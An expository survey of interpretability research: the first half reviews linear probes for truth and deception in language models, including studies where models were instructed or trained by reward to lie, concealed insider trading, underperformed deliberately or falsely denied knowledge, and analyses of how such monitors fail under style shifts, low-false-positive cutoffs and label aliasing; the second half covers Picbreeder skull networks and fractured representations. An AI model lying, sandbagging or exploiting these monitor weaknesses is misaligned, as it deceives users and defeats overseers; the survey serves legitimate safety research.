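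## Truth and deception probes on new kinds of text

If a language model represents whether a statement is true, its activations on "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" should differ in some consistent way. The simplest truth probe uses the same kind of direction as the abstraction score, the average activation vector of some true statements, $\mu_+$, minus that of some false ones, $\mu_-$:

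$$\theta = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

The probe classifies a new statement as true if $\theta \cdot h$ exceeds a cutoff, such as the value halfway between the two groups. Both the direction and the cutoff come from one set of statements, and either can fail on a different kind of text.

### Cities, numbers and Spanish words

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested such probes on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each of their main datasets follows one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "x is larger than y" or "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'". Other datasets contain negated versions of these statements, or pairs of them joined with "and" or "or".

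Some directions transferred across very different topics. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were over 95% accurate on Spanish translations. These probes weren't just detecting probable text. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to tell likely from unlikely words in text that makes no factual claim did worse than chance on datasets where false statements tend to be more probable than true ones.

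Negation is harder. Let $t$ be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let $a$ be 1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they don't. In plain statements $t$ equals $a$, but in negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", $t$ equals $-a$. Suppose the layer stores both, along directions $u$ and $v$ at right angles:

$$h = t\,u + a\,v.$$

The step from false to true is then $2(u + v)$ for plain statements and $2(u - v)$ for negated ones. As with shape and its interaction with colour, the angle between the two steps depends on which component is stronger. In the 13B model, Marks and Tegmark found that the steps pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally in the same direction. They suggest that the model first represents how closely the city and country are associated, and only later whether the statement is true. Training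 on both kinds of statement averages the two steps to $2u$. Adding negated statements improved transfer.

The transfer tests are better evidence about the direction than about the cutoff. Marks and Tegmark subtracted the average activation from their data and used a cutoff of zero, which works when about half the statements are true. If true statements score 1, false ones score −1 and 90% are true, the average is 0.8. Subtracting it leaves true statements at only 0.2, so a little noise can push many of them below zero.

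They also added $\theta$ to the activations of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and checked whether the model changed its verdict. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model became as confident as it is about real statements of the other kind. For Spanish translations in the 13B model, the effects were:

| Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
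|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Logistic regression classified the translations about as accurately as the mean difference did, but its directions were much less effective in interventions. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) to $h$ and some unrelated feature adds (1, 1). The best weights for reading truth are (1, −1), because they cancel out the unrelated feature. But adding (1, −1) to $h$ raises truth by two units and lowers the other feature by one. If the features are independent, the mean difference is (1, 0), and adding it changes only truth.

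The direction for likely text, in the last row of the table, worked fairly well, perhaps because truth and probability are strongly correlated among these translations ($r$ = 0.95). The statements were also simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

### How training could produce a truth direction

Next-word training doesn't label statements as true or false, so it isn't obvious why models trained this way would learn a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that false statements tend to occur together, so recognising one helps a model predict what follows. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as expected by chance.

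They built a toy version with two facts per sequence, each a subject followed by an attribute, like "France's capital" and "Paris". A fraction $\rho$ of the sequences contain two correct attributes, and the rest contain two random ones. If a model can tell from the first fact which kind of sequence it is in, its loss on the second attribute falls by up to one bit when $\rho$ is 0.5, and by about 0.08 bits when $\rho$ is 0.99.

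In their one-layer transformer, the weights compare the attribute the model predicts with the one in the text. If the two match, their contributions to the activation vector largely cancel, so true facts produce shorter vectors. A threshold on a weighted sum can't detect length by itself, as with the recurrent networks that store positions by magnitude. But transformers also divide the vector by its length. For example, suppose every vector contains the same component of length 1, plus a remainder at right angles to it that has length 0 for true facts and $\sqrt{3}$ for false ones. The vectors then have lengths 1 and 2, so after division the shared component is 1 for true facts and 0.5 for false ones, and a cutoff of 0.75 separates them.

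Ravfogel and colleagues proved that weights of this form make true and false facts linearly separable only with the division. In a simplified version of the model, three gradient steps produce the main parts of these weights. When they trained all the parameters of a small transformer, it memorised the facts quickly but separated true from false linearly only much later. A fact counts as "true" here if its attribute is the one that usually follows the subject in the training data. The model is also far simpler than a real language model, so it shows one way that gradient descent can create a truth direction, and there may be others.

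### Honest and deceptive instructions

Detecting a lie differs from recognising a false statement because the model has to produce the falsehood itself. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and co-workers trained linear probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a test. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random lie above a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. But Goldowsky-Dill and co-workers cautioned that their probes were not robust enough to be used as a defence on their own.

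AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a probe scores honest answers −1 and lies 1 on its training data, and flags any score above 0. If a new kind of text lowers every score by 3, honest answers score −4 and lies score −2. The AUROC is still 1, but the probe no longer flags any lies.

Even a well-placed cutoff may miss many lies. If the scores of honest answers and of lies follow bell curves of equal width, and the cutoff flags 1% of honest answers, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 catches about 56% of lies, and one with an AUROC of 0.999 catches about 98%. If only one answer in a thousand is a lie, flagging 1% of honest answers produces about ten false alarms for every lie.

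*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions on 139 lies by Llama-3.3-70B. Most of the lies were denials, in which the model claimed not to know the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests had shown that it did. The probe had an AUROC of 0.936, but a cutoff that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions flagged none of the lies. If the scores followed the bell curves above, a cutoff set on this dataset for a 1% false positive rate would have flagged about 43% of them.

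Al Zami and colleagues also set a separate cutoff for each dataset, chosen to flag 1% of its honest answers. With these cutoffs, the probe caught 32% of the lies on average. Recalibrating this way requires honest answers from the new setting, and the probe can still miss most of the lies.

### Pirates, poets and robots

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether probes can still rank deceptive answers above honest ones when the style changes. Kumar trained the probes on Gemma 3 models that were told to answer factual questions honestly or deceptively. On ordinary answers, AUROC was at least 0.998 for all four model sizes. The models then answered in eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean and sarcastic. Average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter model.

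Adding four of the styles to the training data seemed to fix the probes, which then averaged 0.979 in the 4B model and 0.983 in the 27B model on the four styles they had not seen.

But in the larger model, much of the improvement came from reading layer 34 instead of layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained only on ordinary answers already scored 0.921 on the unseen styles, and broader training data raised this to 0.983. The matching figures for the 4B model are 0.916 and 0.979. The collapse to 0.485 therefore reflects the choice of layer 27 as much as the narrow training data.

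It is also unclear whether these probes detect lies. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. The probes scored these correct answers like the actual lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. Kumar concludes that the probes detect whether the model is working under an instruction to deceive, a signal that might reflect an intention to deceive or merely the prompt.

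A shared format can also make transfer look better than it is. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, each subject had only 12 facts, and every lie followed the same template. *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned to detect that template.

### Truth and the prescribed answer

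A probe can also rank lies almost perfectly in the wrong order. Jayabahu, another single author, showed how the choice of training examples can cause this. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite:

| Who asks | Prescribed answer if the bit is 0 | Prescribed answer if the bit is 1 |
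|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the prescribed answer is always the same as the bit. A probe trained for "truth" on conversations with allies therefore has exactly the same labels as one trained for "the prescribed answer", and the two probes end up the same. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement in the training data perfect aliasing. In the second row, the two labels are always opposite, so if the probe has an AUROC of 0.2 for truth on conversations with rivals, it must have an AUROC of 0.8 for the prescribed answer.

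In the main experiment, Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes fitted only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on conversations with rivals. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the truth was still perfectly readable despite the near-zero score of the first probes.

The equation for city statements offers a simple picture of the reversal. Let $t$ be the true bit and $a$ the model's answer, each written as ±1, with $h = tu + av$ as before. With allies, $t$ equals $a$, so the mean-difference direction is $2(u + v)$. With rivals, $h$ is $t(u - v)$, and its score along that direction is

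$$2t\left(\|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2\right).$$

The probe therefore ranks rivals' conversations correctly if the layer stores the truth more strongly than the answer, and in reverse order if it stores the answer more strongly. The bracket has the same sign as the abstraction score for truth across allies and rivals. Averaging over both kinds of conversation cancels $v$ and leaves $2u$.

Jayabahu's probes used logistic regression rather than mean differences, but the results fit this picture. In the models that Jayabahu plotted, the ally-trained probes that inverted ranked the truth perfectly at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so $a$ was constant and could not reverse the ranking. The ally-trained probe scored 0.815 and 0.969 on these two models.

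Testing a probe on more conversations with allies can't show whether it will fail on conversations with rivals. For one version of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, two probes trained on conversations with allies were both 100% accurate on new conversations of that kind, but with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The perfect score from mixed training also has limits. Those probes had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, which a real monitor may not have. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe could have detected a copy of the input. Jayabahu therefore tested a version in which the model had to compute the bit by comparing two numbers. Probes trained on that task reached 1.000 in one model's later layers. In another model, however, a mixed-trained direction from the original game scored as low as 0.282 on the new task, so it wasn't a general truth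 direction. Adding the mixed-trained direction to the main model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

### One direction or several

Poor transfer may also occur because different kinds of deception have different directions. Kumar's transfer tests on the 27B Gemma model look like strong evidence for this. The AUROCs were:

| Trained on | Instructed lies | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
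|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the new dataset didn't help on average, so a mismatch between layers can't explain the failures. Reversing a probe's sign would turn an AUROC of 0.15 into 0.85, so the two datasets may share a feature that correlates positively with deception in one and negatively in the other.

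Kumar also found that probes limited to the component with the most variance scored 0.61 to 0.80, while probes on 50 components scored at least 0.994. A linear probe on 50 components still computes one weighted sum, which is a single direction in the original space. The results therefore show that this direction isn't the one with the most variance, but they don't justify Kumar's conclusion that there is no single deception direction.

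*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have both general and specialised truth directions. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) transferred well to the other four. They mostly failed (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. Yet a probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

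So poor transfer between two narrow probes doesn't rule out a common direction. The joint result shows that one direction can rank answers in every setting included in training. But the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the result doesn't show that the direction would work in a new setting.

Another dataset used prompts that instructed the model to pretend to be dishonest, and it labeled *true* statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on it scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. A reversal is partly to be expected with those labels, much as "black" and "mine" stop referring to the same discs in Othello when the turn changes.

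Ying and colleagues predicted how well probes transfer with an $R^2$ of 0.98, using a modified cosine between probe directions that weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it. The ordinary cosine gave an $R^2$ of only 0.56. The modified cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it avoids the rescaling problem that Yao and colleagues identified. The close fit is partly expected, because if one probe already works on a dataset, another probe with similar scores should work too. Computing the modified cosine also requires a probe trained on the new dataset, so nobody can use it to predict how a probe will do on lies that haven't been labelled.

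Other experiments also found that the best probe depends on the setting. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in performance to the system prompts used for training. Choosing a single probe for all kinds of deception raised AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because it relies on choosing probes after seeing their results. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and that even a simple instruction to judge correctness changes how well the directions generalise.

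Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, provide evidence that a probe trained on narrow data can miss a direction that transfers. They trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play deception, and it scored 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. When they retrained it on the same data using only about 14 selected components of the activations, the scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832.

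A direction that transferred was therefore available, but training on the role-play examples did not favour it. This is an example of Cover's problem of ambiguous new points. But Yoo and Skapars chose the components using labelled examples of the new kinds of deception, so this isn't a method for catching unfamiliar lies. When a language model instead chose components without those labels, using descriptions of what they seemed to represent, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. The study covers one model and one training dataset.

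### Directions from role-play

A third explanation is that a language model plays a character, and that deception is a trait of the character more than of the particular lie. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had models with 3 and 8 billion parameters answer questions as honest characters, such as a fact checker, and as deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction for detecting deception, which required no labelled lies. This direction performed better than chance on several unseen datasets, and probes that used only the main differences between characters generally transferred better than probes that used the full activations.

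Al Zami and colleagues tested an expanded version on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.3-70B, the persona direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 across datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. It also scored higher than such probes in Mistral and Gemma, but lower in Qwen (0.453 versus 0.559).

The persona direction's advantage in Llama may come more from the breadth of its training data than from the personas. Excluding the false denials of knowledge, a probe trained on all the other datasets together scored 0.915, almost the same as the persona direction's 0.917.

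On the false denials, the persona direction mostly tracked the wording of the replies. The model said it didn't know something in almost all of the lies but in only a minority of the honest answers, so even a random direction could score up to 0.926, barely below the supervised probe's 0.936. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies and honest replies with identical wording, "I do not know the answer." The persona direction scored 0.721, within the range of random directions, which reached 0.733.

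They then built a direction meant to track whether the model knows the answer. They made the model give the same denial after questions it could answer and after questions nobody could answer, and took the difference between the average activations in the two cases. On the identical replies, this direction scored 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, above the range of scores from random directions. It scored just above that range in Qwen and within it in Gemma, where the test included only 34 lies. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so this test can't fully separate what the model knows from what the question is about.

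## The Picbreeder skull, evolved and trained by SGD

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. One evolved through people's choices on a website called Picbreeder, and the other learned the picture by SGD. Both networks are small enough that researchers can see everything their units do, whereas in a language model they can look at only a tiny fraction.

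Each network produces only one picture. Its inputs are a pixel's coordinates $x$ and $y$, the pixel's distance from the centre and a constant, and its outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on all 256 × 256 pixels gives the picture. A hidden unit produces one number per pixel, so we can draw its activations as a picture that shows how it responds to all 65,536 inputs. Applying a cutoff to the unit divides its picture into two regions.

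### Breeding a skull

Picbreeder ran from 2008 until about 2016. It showed a user 15 pictures, and the user chose one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then randomly altered and combined the parents' networks to make the next 15. NEAT could add units and connections as well as change weights, so the networks started small and grew. Users could publish their pictures for others to breed from, and the site set no target.

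The evolved networks have irregular wiring, with connections that skip layers. Kumar and colleagues tried training the skull network's original wiring from random weights, but all three attempts got stuck. They therefore converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one that computes exactly the same function, adding units that pass values on unchanged. They then trained a network with the same layers and activation functions from random weights, taking 100,000 steps to minimise the squared error. They call this "conventional SGD", although each step used every pixel instead of a random sample. The resulting skull looks identical to the original.

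In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Some units show the overall shape of the skull, and others show the eyes, nose or mouth. When Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. Most changes left a recognisable skull.

The SGD copy's units show irregular patches, and nothing symmetric appears until the output layer. Changing any single weight distorted the skull, almost always breaking its symmetry. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results. For example, one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side, while weights in the SGD copy that change the apple's size also change its stem. Copies with only ReLU units were disordered too, since their units showed skull shapes overlaid with fine, erratic patterns that cancelled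 out in the output.

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if the information for a single concept is split into disconnected pieces, each used in a different context. They call it entangled if functions that should be independent affect one another, as with the size of the apple and its stem. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each concept appears once and can change without affecting the others. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training a network for a fixed objective, typically by SGD, tends to produce representations that are fractured and entangled.

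### A correct threshold on a fractured layer

By the last-layer argument, a threshold on the last hidden layer can separate bright pixels from dark ones equally well in both the evolved network and the SGD-trained one, however disordered their internal representations are.

A smaller example shows what the readout leaves out. Suppose a picture should be bright wherever $x$ is above 0.5 or below −0.5. Network A has a single unit, $|x|$, and a cutoff of 0.5. Network B has two units,

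$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x - 0.5), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(-x - 0.5),$$

and a cutoff of 0 on their sum. Both networks are right for every $x$. Now reduce one weight on $x$ from 1 to 0.8. In A, the bright regions start at 0.625 and −0.625, so the picture stays symmetric. In B, if we change the weight in $h_1$, the right-hand region starts at 0.625 but the left-hand one still starts at −0.5.

The two networks are equally accurate but have different parallelism scores. In B, going from dark to bright moves the activations along the first axis on the right of the picture and along the second axis on the left, so the score is 0. In A, both changes increase the same unit, so the score is 1. Fracture in this example means that the two changes don't share a direction. But A's layer holds less information, because $|x|$ doesn't show which side of the picture a pixel is on. A linear probe could tell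 the left bright region from the right one in B but not in A.

For the skull, Kumar and colleagues relied on the units' pictures and the effects of changing weights. They didn't fit probes or compute such scores, so we don't know how well a linear probe could find, say, the mouth in the middle layers of the SGD copy.

### Would a rotation reveal order?

The disentanglement benchmarks showed that a well-organised code can look mixed if we inspect it one unit at a time. Perhaps the SGD copy has tidy features along directions that don't line up with its individual units.

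Kumar and colleagues tested this in two ways. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which each layer's activations vary most, and drew a picture for each one. These pictures looked slightly more orderly than those of the units, but far less orderly than the evolved network's. They also changed a random column of a random layer's weight matrix along a random direction, which is equivalent to changing a single weight after a random rotation. The SGD copy's picture still became distorted, while the evolved network's picture changed in meaningful ways and kept its symmetry.

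This answer is convincing for symmetry. If every unit in a layer has a symmetric picture, so does every weighted sum of those units, and therefore no rotation can remove the symmetry. A rotation also can't make every picture symmetric if some were asymmetric before it.

Random directions are a weak test for whether a network has separate controls for features such as the mouth. Suppose a layer of 25 units had one direction that controlled only the mouth. A random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.2 with it, so changing the weights along the random direction would mostly alter other things. Finding the mouth direction would require a search, for example by training an intervention to open the mouth without changing anything else.

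### Selected pictures and an unusual path

The detailed comparison covers three of the thousands of images on Picbreeder. Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to print, trying to show both kinds of network at their best while keeping the examples representative. They published the full set, so readers can check the selection, but they give no numerical measure of disorder. They cite a 2018 study by Joost Huizinga and co-workers, which found that well-separated features were common in Picbreeder networks, so the skull is probably not unusual among them.

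A more serious problem is that Picbreeder's selection favoured the property that the weight changes measure. A lineage continued only when random changes to a network produced pictures that people liked, so networks whose pictures degraded under small changes would tend to have fewer appealing offspring. SGD had no comparable pressure toward robustness, since its loss depended only on the picture at the current weights. The evolved network is robust, but the comparison doesn't show that SGD would fail to produce a robust network if the training rewarded robustness.

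The order of discovery may also matter. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and a face with eyes and a mouth also came before the skull. Kumar and colleagues argue that the later network inherited these regularities, whereas the SGD network was trained directly on the finished picture and learned the two sides separately. They also mention a 2011 study by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley in which NEAT evolved networks towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without human selection. Those networks had many more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that aiming at a fixed target matters more than the choice between NEAT and SGD, although a larger network isn't necessarily fractured.

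The task does little to favour a network that uses the skull's symmetry. The network trains on every pixel of a single picture, so there are no new inputs on which it could make mistakes by learning the two halves separately. An image classifier has to handle photographs it wasn't trained on, which may favour features that it can reuse. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on two, four or eight skulls to see whether its representation becomes unified, but they leave that experiment to others.

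### From one skull to language models

Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models also have fractured representations. They worry that this could harm generalisation, creativity and the ability to keep learning, especially where training data is scarce. Their evidence from large models consists mostly of inconsistent behaviour. For example, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. An image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

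Such failures could come from separate mechanisms for separate contexts, but they don't show that the model has them. A model could use the same addition mechanism for both lists and misread the numbers in the list of animals. GPT-4 solved the counting problem, but Kumar and colleagues point out that this could mean either that its representation had become unified or that its separate rules covered more cases. Behaviour alone can't test the hypothesis if failures count as evidence of fracture and successes don't count against it.

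*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence from language models as mixed. It counts regular structures such as the weekday circle as signs of good representation, but also cites a study in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning. It suggests that a model may represent well-covered topics in a unified way and rarer ones in fragments. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) argues from theory, without experiments, that minimising training error systematically produces fractured representations.

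### Language models as breeders

If human selection explains the evolved skull, replacing the humans should help show what matters about that selection. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt Picbreeder in which vision-language models, which process images and text, chose the parents. Each session lasted 20 generations, after which the model published one picture for later sessions to breed from.

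One of these runs produced a rough skull. Earle and colleagues varied each of the network's weights and looked at those that changed the picture most. The changes were fairly smooth, and most of the altered pictures still resembled skulls, unlike those from Kumar and colleagues' SGD copy. But no weight cleanly controlled the mouth or the eyes, so the network's internal representation seems to fall between those of the evolved and the SGD-trained skulls.

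Earle and colleagues caution that the new skull is less refined than the original, and that NEAT differs from SGD on a fixed architecture. They also didn't train an SGD copy of their own skull, which would have been a better comparison. The search also had a loose goal, because the instructions told the models to evolve pictures of familiar objects. The result fits the idea that a gradual search without a fixed target produces more orderly networks, but with only one skull, we can't tell whether the order came from that kind of search or from NEAT.

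### A loss that rewards regular units

Sheppard and colleagues kept gradient descent and changed the loss instead. They trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the main network's activations and reconstruct them. The main network then minimised

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{reconstruction}},$$

so it had to solve its task using activations that the autoencoder could compress. In one version, the autoencoder reduced each unit's whole picture to two numbers, plus labels for the unit's layer and activation function. In another, it compressed the activations of a whole layer for one pixel at a time. Rescaling the activations to a standard size prevented the main network from lowering the penalty merely by shrinking them. The autoencoder learned only from the activations it already reconstructed best, so that it wouldn't adapt to the irregular ones.

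They tested this on Picbreeder's butterfly. In successful runs, more units had symmetric pictures than after ordinary training, and some showed the butterfly's main shape. But the results depended on the random starting weights, and the networks reproduced the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Many units in the first version were also near-copies of one another. So gradient descent can make the inside of a network more regular, but these pictures don't show that it gave each feature its own part of the network, as evolution did for the apple.

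The second experiment measured grokking, the delayed generalisation that also appeared in the single-unit network learning a square. A small transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of the 9,312 possible problems. Sheppard and colleagues recorded when it first reached 99% accuracy on the other half. These are the median numbers of training steps over eight runs:

| Activations that the autoencoder compressed | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
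|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| Each attention weight, across problems | 8,000 | 11,000 |
| A layer's attention weights, per problem | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| Each hidden unit, across problems | 48,000 | Only 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| A layer's hidden units, per problem | 31,000 | 66,000 |

Attention weights determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier position in its input. At best, the added loss made generalisation about 12 times faster with weight decay and 114 times faster without it, but two of the eight runs used to calculate the 114 figure never generalised within the limit of 4 million steps.

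These ratios count only the main network's steps and exclude the computation used to train the autoencoder. Sheppard and colleagues also tuned the added loss by trial and error, but fixed weight decay at a value that gave reliable generalisation after about 100,000 steps. Tuning the baseline for speed might have narrowed the gap.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the autoencoder learning what regular activations look like. When the autoencoder kept its random starting weights and compressed one layer at a time, the transformer still needed only 33,000 steps for attention weights and 41,000 for hidden units. So part of the improvement in those versions comes from forcing activations through any narrow bottleneck.

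Unlike the skull, this task has held-out inputs, so it can be used to relate a network's internal representations to its performance on new data. In one run with weight decay alone, the transformer solved 99% of its training problems in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to reach 99% on the held-out ones. For tens of thousands of steps, weighted sums of the last layer picked out the right answers to the training problems while held-out accuracy stayed near zero. The units' responses became regular only gradually during that time.

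The same group has also begun to study whether orderly networks learn new tasks without losing old ones. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) again uses Picbreeder networks as the orderly examples and compares them with disordered ones.
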